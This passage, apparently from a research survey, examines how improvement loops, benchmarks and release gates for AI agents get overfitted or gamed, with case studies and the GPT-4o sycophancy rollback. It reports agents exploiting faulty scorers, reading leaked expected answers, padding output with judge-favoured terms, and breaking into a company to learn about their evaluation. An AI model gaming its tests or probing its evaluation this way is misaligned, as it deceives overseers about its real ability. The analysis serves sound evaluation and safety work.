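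Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, argue that successful models also have short descriptions. They imagine an expert who knows everything that was known when the test set was created and nothing discovered since. The expert knows older training techniques by name but needs any newer one explained, since researchers may have adopted it because it did well on the test. The description-length bound then uses the number of bits the expert needs to reproduce a model's result. For ResNet-152, a well-known ImageNet model, Arora and Zhang estimate 426 to 1,032 bits, depending on how they count. The model's measured error was 4.49%, where an error means that the true class was not among its top five guesses. With these estimates, the bound puts its true error at no more than 7.4 to 9.5%. Bertran and colleagues later tested the same explanation on research agents.

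Researchers may also have limited the feedback unintentionally. Recht and colleagues suggest that the field mostly builds on models that beat the previous best, which is roughly how the Ladder works.

### Many candidates and few tasks

These explanations apply only partly to improvement loops. Candidates that revise the same prompt probably agree on most tasks, although randomness in the agent's outputs lowers the agreement. Many edits are also short. But neither fact gives much protection when the test is small. With 200 tasks, a description of 426 bits would allow an error of over 85 points, which is too loose a limit to be useful.

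Suppose a loop tests 240 equally good candidates on 40 tasks, and any two candidates agree on 85% of the tasks. By luck alone, the best would score roughly 12 points above the average. With the same level of agreement, the lead would be only about 2 points in the speech competition, which had 24,263 submissions and 3,171 public items. The lead is smaller despite a hundred times as many submissions because the test is much larger.

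People also chose most of the models in these studies, often over months or years, and Kaggle contestants knew that a private score would decide the result. An agent told to raise its selection score may behave differently when it tests hundreds of candidates in a few days. The low overfitting on ImageNet and Kaggle is therefore weak evidence that this kind of automated selection is safe.

The ARC Prize, a competition in abstract reasoning puzzles, more closely resembles a loop. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024 contestants had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and that the organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting. Even if the contestants had fixed all their submissions in advance, the standard bound on the error in a score would be 25 points for 10,000 submissions and 100 tasks, compared with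 14 for a single submission.

### Leaks, private trials and faulty tests

Language models train on much of the internet, so a model may have seen a public benchmark's answers before anyone tests it. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a check of GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The model solved all ten older problems and none of the ten recent ones. Private questions can leak too, because an evaluator testing a commercial model usually has to send every question to the company that runs it, which could store the questions and train on them.

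Chatbot Arena reduces this risk by letting visitors write the questions. They compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and these votes determine the models' ranking. But a developer can still test many versions of a model there and publish only the one that scores highest. According to Truong and colleagues, Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 this way. If 27 equally good versions had independent scores, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high. New votes after publication would dilute that advantage, and a rating based only on new votes would remove it.

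*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, criticises Chatbot Arena for treating developers unequally. Truong and colleagues report that leading companies' models appeared in comparisons more often and stayed on the site longer than openly available models, and that this distorted the ranking. The site's operators disputed the study's conclusions.

A benchmark can also fail because its scoring is wrong. In 2026, OpenAI audited two benchmarks in which agents repair software. It found faulty tests in both SWE-bench Verified, audited in February, and SWE-Bench Pro, audited in July. The February audit also found evidence that models had seen some of the problems in training.

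Several experiments on improvement loops used these benchmarks. A model's exposure to the benchmark tasks in training can raise the scores of both the starting harness and the evolved one, so it doesn't necessarily create a false gain. It could create one if the evolved harness makes the model better at recalling a published fix.

Faulty tests are a more direct problem for a gate. Suppose the tests for 50 of 500 tasks reject every correct repair that lacks some detail the task never mentions. An agent that repairs everything correctly but never guesses those details scores 90%. To score higher, the search has to find candidates that guess them. Held-out tasks with the same kind of fault would reward the same guessing, as they would any other shortcut that works across the benchmark.

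### Public and private tests

Keeping a test secret makes leaks less likely but prevents outsiders from checking it. Truong and colleagues propose keeping the test's content private, including the questions, answers and scoring rules, and changing it regularly. Its makers would publish the design, meaning what they want to measure and the evidence that the test measures it. The SAT, an American university admission test, already works much like this. Its makers keep current questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

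The AI benchmark HELM, from Stanford University, publishes nearly all its questions, model outputs and scoring code, so anyone can check the results, but developers can also train on the questions. SEAL, a benchmark from the company Scale AI, keeps its questions private, so outsiders can't verify its rankings. Scale AI also prepares training data for clients, who could have an unfair advantage if that data resembles the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also uses secret images to test face-recognition software, but as a government body it has no commercial stake in the results.

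Truong and colleagues review economic models of gaming, and in most of them hidden or random scoring discourages it. In others, participants pool their results to work out the hidden rules, or the secrecy makes the assessment less accurate.

Publishing only the design also wouldn't reveal the kind of fault OpenAI found, because someone has to read an individual test to see that it rejects a correct repair. Anyone could have done this for SWE-bench Verified, since its tasks are public. A private benchmark would need an independent auditor with access to the tasks, or its owners would have to publish old tasks when they replace them.

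Competitions with fresh tasks can also combine secrecy with outside checking. Kaggle staff, who have a stake in such competitions, argue for them in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025). They write that the low overfitting on Kaggle's public leaderboards deeply surprised them, and that they worry more about leaks. One safeguard they discuss is collecting the test data only after the submission deadline. Contestants cannot have trained on such data, and the organisers can publish it afterwards for others to check.

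New tasks take a lot of work to create, and scores from different rounds may not be comparable. Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and models still scored more than 10 points lower on it. A gate that compares a candidate's score on new tasks with the incumbent's score on old ones could therefore reject a real improvement because the new tasks are harder. It should run both versions on the new tasks, since the ranking of the ImageNet models hardly changed when their scores fell.

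## Case reports from improvement loops and a model release

Most developers who run an improvement loop have far fewer tasks than ImageNet or Kaggle. Their reports seldom include a comparison run without the safeguards, so readers can't tell how much a safeguard helped. But the reports describe faults that a controlled experiment would have removed in advance, such as a score that rewarded worse results.

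### A gate in two stages

Nakajima (2026), in *Regimes*, describes a loop that repairs an agent that answers questions about long chat histories. The questions come from LongMemEval, a 500-question benchmark. In most failures, the agent had been given the right passage, so the loop mainly edits the agent's reading instructions. It can also change how the agent ranks passages.

A candidate must first pass automatic checks on its code and run without crashing. The gate then tests it on 50 questions on which the proposer has studied failures. The candidate must reduce the type of failure it targets without lowering overall accuracy. If it does, the gate tests it on 100 held-out questions, the selection set, and promotes it if it doesn't lower accuracy there. Candidates that fail on the 50 questions are never tested on the held-out ones, so fewer decisions depend on the held-out data.

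Nakajima ran the loop on five random splits of the benchmark and labels each run by its random seed.

| Run | Candidates | Rejected on the 50 questions | Rejected on the 100 held-out questions | Promoted | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Seed 11 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Seed 23 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Seed 5 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Seed 101 | 14 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

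One more candidate, in the seed 11 run, failed the code check. Only two of the 16 candidates that reached the held-out questions failed on them, although Nakajima says in the abstract that those questions led to the rejection of many overfitted candidates. The other 27 rejected candidates failed on the questions the proposer had studied, so they were poor repairs rather than overfitted ones. Overfitting did occur in an earlier run, where the accepted changes gained 18 points on the development questions and only 4 on the held-out ones.

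### Promotions that do not add up

In the seed 5 run, the four promotions had measured gains of 8, 5, 8 and 10 points, yet the final agent was only 10 points better than the starting one. In the seed 101 run, five edits to the reading instructions had measured gains of 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 points, and a change to how passages were ranked gained 5, but the final agent was 1 point better than the starting one.

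If the gate measured every version exactly and compared each candidate with a version that included all earlier promotions, the gains would have to add up. Let A₀ be the accuracy of the starting agent and Aₖ its accuracy after k promotions. Then

(A₁ − A₀) + (A₂ − A₁) + … + (Aₙ − Aₙ₋₁) = Aₙ − A₀.

Nakajima gives two reasons for the mismatch, one of which is noise. The gate retests both versions each time, and Nakajima estimates that an unchanged agent's score varies by 2 to 4 points. The gate also accepts any candidate that scores at least as high as the incumbent. If the two versions get different results on 12 of the 100 questions, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent passes 61% of the time, and one that is truly 2 points worse passes 38% of the time. Since the gate keeps the luckier candidates, the gains it records are too high on average.

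Nakajima's other reason is that later edits repaired questions that earlier edits had already repaired. But overlap alone can't make the sum of the gains wrong, because a candidate should show no gain on a question the incumbent already answers correctly.

Another possible explanation is that each new edit to the instructions overwrote the previous one, so that removing the last candidate took the agent back to something like its starting instructions. The published counts would fit this. In the seed 5 run, the last candidate fixed 11 answers and broke one compared with the agent without it, and the final agent had the same counts compared with the starting agent. In the seed 101 run, both comparisons give seven fixed and six broken. Nakajima writes that the comparison kept earlier promotions in place, but also that accuracy without the candidate stayed near 79% instead of rising.

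If this explanation is right, the gate was in effect anchored to the starting agent. It let an edit worth nothing replace one worth 9 points because both did at least as well as that agent. Feng and colleagues' simulated gate had the same weakness when they anchored it to the original version. Jiang and colleagues' HarnessEvolve would protect against either cause, because it regularly returns to the best accepted version.

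Nakajima proposes requiring a gain of about 2 points and stopping when gains level off, but has not tested either rule. The threshold alone would be a weak filter, because a candidate no better than the current procedure would still gain 2 points or more 39% of the time if their results differed on 12 questions.

Nakajima used the same 100 held-out questions to decide promotions and to measure the reported gains. Because there was no final test set, the best run's 10-point gain partly reflects selection on those questions, and Nakajima recommends adding a third set. As a partial check, Nakajima repeated the five runs with a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the proposer. Three splits ended with gains of 11, 9 and 6 points, and the other two had no promotions. The effect therefore doesn't depend on one proposer, but the check used the same held-out questions.

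The gate also measured only overall accuracy. In the seed 7 run, the promoted edit fixed ten held-out answers and broke two. One of the two questions it broke asked how many times the user had worn a pair of shoes. The new instructions told the agent to use the most recent value for questions in that category, but this one required adding up several occasions. A per-case regression test that allowed no newly broken answers would have blocked the edit, along with its ten fixes.

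Another instruction in the same edit told the agent not to say that it couldn't find something when the evidence was present. This could lead an agent to invent answers when the evidence is missing. The agent correctly handled all six held-out questions with missing evidence, both before and after the edit. But six out of six is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 61%, so the test could have missed a large drop.

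### Holdouts too small to decide

At the start of a run, Wahi froze a split of the largest contract-review suite into 81 training cases and 19 held-out cases, which the proposer never saw. One round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out ones. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence and calls this the one place where the evidence supports claiming that the edits work on new cases.

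The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. A 10.5-point gain on 19 cases is a net gain of two cases. If the old and new prompts got different results on only those two, an edit with no real effect would do better on both a quarter of the time. A rerun alone could also change the result by one case. The training gain of nine cases is more substantial, but the proposer had seen those cases.

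In Wahi's smaller holdouts, which had four to eight cases, a single case was worth 12 to 25 points. Wahi compares such a holdout to a smoke alarm, useful only for detecting gross failure, and skips it for suites with fewer than 20 cases. The system doesn't use even the 19-case holdout to accept or reject edits. It keeps an edit if the training pass rate doesn't fall, and issues a warning if the training score rises while the held-out score does not. This avoids most adaptive reuse, because held-out results don't select the next prompt, but an overfitted edit stays in place unless someone acts on the warning.

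The Infinity Machine, an agent for research problems, rewrites its own prompts, tools and stored advice. Its gate used even fewer tasks. There were three development tasks, such as planning short routes, and two held-out tasks, merging intervals and packing items into bins. Each version ran once on each task. The gate accepts a candidate if neither the development average nor the held-out average falls by more than 0.03 and the candidate costs at most 1.5 times as much to run as the incumbent. A gain above 0.3 must wait for human review because an improvement that large may indicate a fault.

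Only one candidate went through this gate. It added four pieces of advice that the system had drawn from its first 16 runs, including one to try a restricted search for about a minute before spending a large budget on it. *Infinity Machine* reports the results:

| Measure | Incumbent | Candidate | Gate's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, development tasks | 0.927 | 0.944 | Passed |
| Average score, held-out tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | Passed |
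| Cost of the runs | $2.72 | $5.50 | Failed: 2.02 times the incumbent's cost |

The advice made the agent run more experiments, which doubled its cost. The 0.017 gain was smaller than the change the gate treats as noise. Both versions scored perfectly on the held-out tasks, so those tasks could reveal a loss but not an improvement. The scores gave little reason to promote the candidate, but the gate doesn't require a clear gain and would have promoted it if there had been no cost limit.

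The cost limit works like a relative floor on a measure where lower is better. As with other relative floors, slack can accumulate, since two promotions in a row at the limit would raise the cost to 2.25 times its original level. Cost is also noisy when each task runs only once, though a ratio of 2.02 is well over the limit. After this rejection, the system kept its original procedure. *Infinity Machine* states that all its research results came from that procedure and that it has no evidence yet of self-improvement on these problems.

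### Faults in the scoring

The Infinity Machine's main loop also searches for solutions to particular problems, and faults in the scoring did more damage there. Agents exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within a single iteration. One task was to find the smallest neural network that can add two ten-digit numbers. After getting down to five adjustable numbers, the agents cut the count to one by writing the other four into the program as constants. Another task was to find signs of planets in telescope data, where a planet passing in front of a star dims it. The scorer limited the credit for common finds but not for single dips in brightness. One agent wrote in its notebook that these dips could earn extra credit, and then submitted 240 of them.

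The agents disclosed both loopholes in their own notes or reports before the operator found them in the scores. Checking those notes therefore takes little effort, but it works only if the agents disclose the loopholes they use. Of the 104 runs in the main set of experiments, 39 beat their starting solution. In eight of those 39, all or part of the gain came from a scoring fault that the operator later fixed.

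Hidden data did not prevent these false gains when the same faulty rules were used to score it. In the telescope task, correcting the scorer reduced the score of one set of finds from 94.5 to 30.5 on the public data and from 77.5 to 21.75 on hidden data from later observations. Problems with an exact checker had no separate hidden data, and their private score came from running the same checker again.

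In three more runs, agents wrote the scorer themselves. In one, the operator named a published table of sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparisons that put any set of values in order, and the agent chose to work on networks for 31 values. Fewer comparisons are better, and the best known network of that size uses 180. The agent entered the scoring range backwards, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364.

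Three checks missed the error because none of them tested whether a better network got a higher score. An automatic test confirmed that the scorer accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones. A second agent tried to get invalid networks past the scorer, and all 23 attempts failed. A third agent confirmed that the final network sorted every input. The error did no harm because no agent found a network with 179 comparisons. If one had, the system would have treated that network as worse and left it out of the report. The operator had made the same mistake when setting up a chip-design task. A developer can catch this mistake by scoring two known solutions and confirming that the better one gets the higher score.

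Nakajima found a similar fault before the main experiments. The evaluation never loaded edits to the reading instructions, so every such edit appeared to bring no gain and the gate rejected it. All the software tests had passed. Without this discovery, Nakajima would have concluded that the loop could not fix the agent's most common type of failure. Wang and Qi's method, which changes something that should affect the score and checks whether it does, would also expose this fault.

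In one of Wahi's loops, a language model judged whether an agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers, and it gave a lot of weight to certain key terms. The optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with standard wording full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faults in contracts. This was clear from comparing the pass rate with fault detection, but a holdout scored by the same judge would have shown an improvement, because the judge would have rewarded the same wording.

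In some of Wahi's early runs, agents could open files and read the expected answers in results left in their workspace from earlier evaluations. They scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases. After Wahi cleared the workspace and removed their tools, the same instructions scored 68.1%. Holding out some of the cases would probably not have helped, because the stored files would have contained those answers too.

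A faulty test case exposed the cheating by accident. It expected the agent to report a full stop in an ordinary introductory sentence as a serious legal violation. No honest analysis would produce that answer, but these agents gave it. Wahi now adds such impossible cases on purpose and calls them canaries. If an agent passes one, the system stops promotions and starts an audit. A canary can detect a leak that nobody anticipated, but an agent that recognised it could deliberately fail it.

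Telling agents not to look at a test is weak protection when they have tools. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into an outside company, apparently to learn how their evaluation worked. Developers therefore have to enforce secrecy with access controls.

### Reviewing the edits themselves

A gate can also inspect the contents of an edit. In HarnessEvolve's check for copied answers, a language model rates the amount of copying in each edited file from 0 to 1. If any file scores above 0.8, the gate sends the edit back with a reason. The proposer can revise it up to three times before the system drops it.

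The check is needed partly because the method makes copying easy. The agent first solves each training task while seeing the correct answer, and the proposer then compares a failed attempt with this guided one to find where they diverged. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on telecom questions, final accuracy was 86.9% with these comparisons and 57.8% without them. Removing the copying check lowered accuracy by 6.8 points.

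The check compares edits only with the failed training cases, and a proposer that receives a reason for each rejection can learn what the reviewing model will accept. Wahi recognises the same risk in a similar arrangement, where a patch accepted on the third attempt may be an improvement on the earlier ones or may only suit the reviewer more. A copying check also can't detect a shortcut that applies to the whole benchmark, such as those that Zhu and colleagues built into their accounting tasks.

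Wahi's reviewing model looks for about ten or more consecutive words copied from a training case, and for names or numbers that appear in only one case. Wahi also notes that an edit may limit the length of a contract because a professional standard requires it, or because three failed cases happened to exceed that length. The two edits can be identical, but only the one based on the standard has a reason to work on new contracts. No comparison of texts can tell them apart, so a reviewer would have to know where the number came from.

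Such reviews use far fewer tokens than testing. In one run with the 100-case suite, diagnosing failures, writing the edit and reviewing it used about 15,000 tokens, while running the suite used about 45 million. A developer could therefore add several more reviews with almost no increase in total token use. The tests would still be needed, because Wahi's reviewing model approved all six edits that later lowered the pass rate.

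People sometimes catch what automatic checks miss. Wahi credits fixed checks with 13 interventions, including one against an edit that replaced a whole scoring guide with a placeholder. Elsewhere, Wahi writes that the gate promoted this edit and that only a human audit caught it. If that account is correct, the fixed checks stopped at most 12 edits.

*Self-improving agents still need humans* (2026) describes how the developers of goose, a coding agent, involve people before goose writes any edits. They run goose on Terminal-Bench and look for tasks where it failed and another harness succeeded. Goose compares the two attempts and explains the difference. A person then reads several of these explanations, decides on a general lesson and asks goose to implement it. The developers worry that without this step, goose might write a separate skill for every benchmark task. They usually test with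 a mid-range model rather than the strongest one, to get enough failures to learn from.

Two of the resulting fixes are useful well beyond the benchmark. Goose sometimes kept exploring after it had enough information, until it ran out of turns, so the developers now tell it how many turns it has used. They also restored a tool for opening image files from disk, which they had removed by accident when they introduced a better way to add images to a conversation. They discovered the loss when goose tried to analyse an image with a programming library while the successful agent viewed it directly.

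The missing image tool was a plain regression, and a test that had goose describe an image on disk would have caught it immediately. Human review found it later and less directly, but no one had to think of that test in advance. The account doesn't compare this loop with one that runs without people, so it can't show how many benchmark tricks the review prevented. Zhao and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because lessons they had checked by hand mostly failed to help on new tasks. The goose developers require a lesson to be correct and to explain several failures at once, but they have not measured whether the second requirement makes the difference.

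### Agents that propose training methods

AI systems can also select procedures for training other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude agents developed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in a language model, including deception, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules). The agents tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general capability.

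The condition on capability acts as a floor. It rules out a model that resists every jailbreak by refusing every request, which would be useless. Using several benchmarks also makes it harder to succeed with a trick that works on only one.

Chen and colleagues then tested the strongest methods in three settings that differed from the search. They used a held-out safety benchmark, which can reveal methods that fit only the original tests. They ran audits with Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations with a user who tries to provoke bad behaviour. They also applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on. The improvements carried over in all three tests, which is stronger evidence than a random split of one benchmark would have provided.

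Anthropic's researchers also compared the agents with human researchers on deception. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. For example, closing 85% of the gap would raise a score of 60% to 94%. The agents tested repeatedly, so some of their gain may reflect selection on the benchmarks. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

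Anthropic writes in its summary that the fixes did not degrade capabilities, while Chen and colleagues write that the methods largely preserved them. The weaker wording allows for some loss, and even a small average loss can hide a large loss in one skill.

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-characterised failures, meaning those that public benchmarks already measure, and write that automating research on them may be practical in the near term. The title of another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, drops this qualification. The qualification matters because a search like this cannot reduce a failure that nobody measures, and its results would not show if it made one worse.

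### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version had a failure that the release process did not measure. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. People had decided to replace the incumbent with a candidate that had better scores, which is the kind of decision that a gate automates in an improvement loop.

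OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, longer account, published on 2 May, explained how the model had passed the company's checks. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

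Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, and a trial in which a small share of users received the new version. Both had favourable results. Some expert testers who talked with the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so no score backed their doubts. OpenAI released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

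The user trial was poor protection because it shared much of the new training signal's bias. People who give a thumbs-up to flattery in training data will probably also like a flattering model in a short trial, and a larger trial would not have removed this bias. The testers' impressions were imprecise, but they depended less on whether a reply was pleasant.

A floor on sycophancy could have stopped the release regardless of the other results. Suppose OpenAI had kept 500 test conversations in which a user describes a reckless plan, and the old model encouraged the user in 10% of them. With 3 points of slack, the company would have rejected any new model that did so in more than 13%. An update that raised the rate to 25% would have failed, even if it also raised user approval. 500 conversations would have been enough to detect that increase, since the standard error of a rate near 10% is only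 about 1.3 points at that sample size.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trials look good. The company planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new versions early and comment on them.

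The test for sycophancy is an ordinary floor, and it covers only the failure that had already happened. The rule about testers' judgement is broader, because it can block a release over a problem that has no test yet. It is also harder to apply consistently. Testers will sometimes feel uneasy about a model that is fine, and unless the company records how often their doubts turn out to be justified, it can't tell how much weight to give them.
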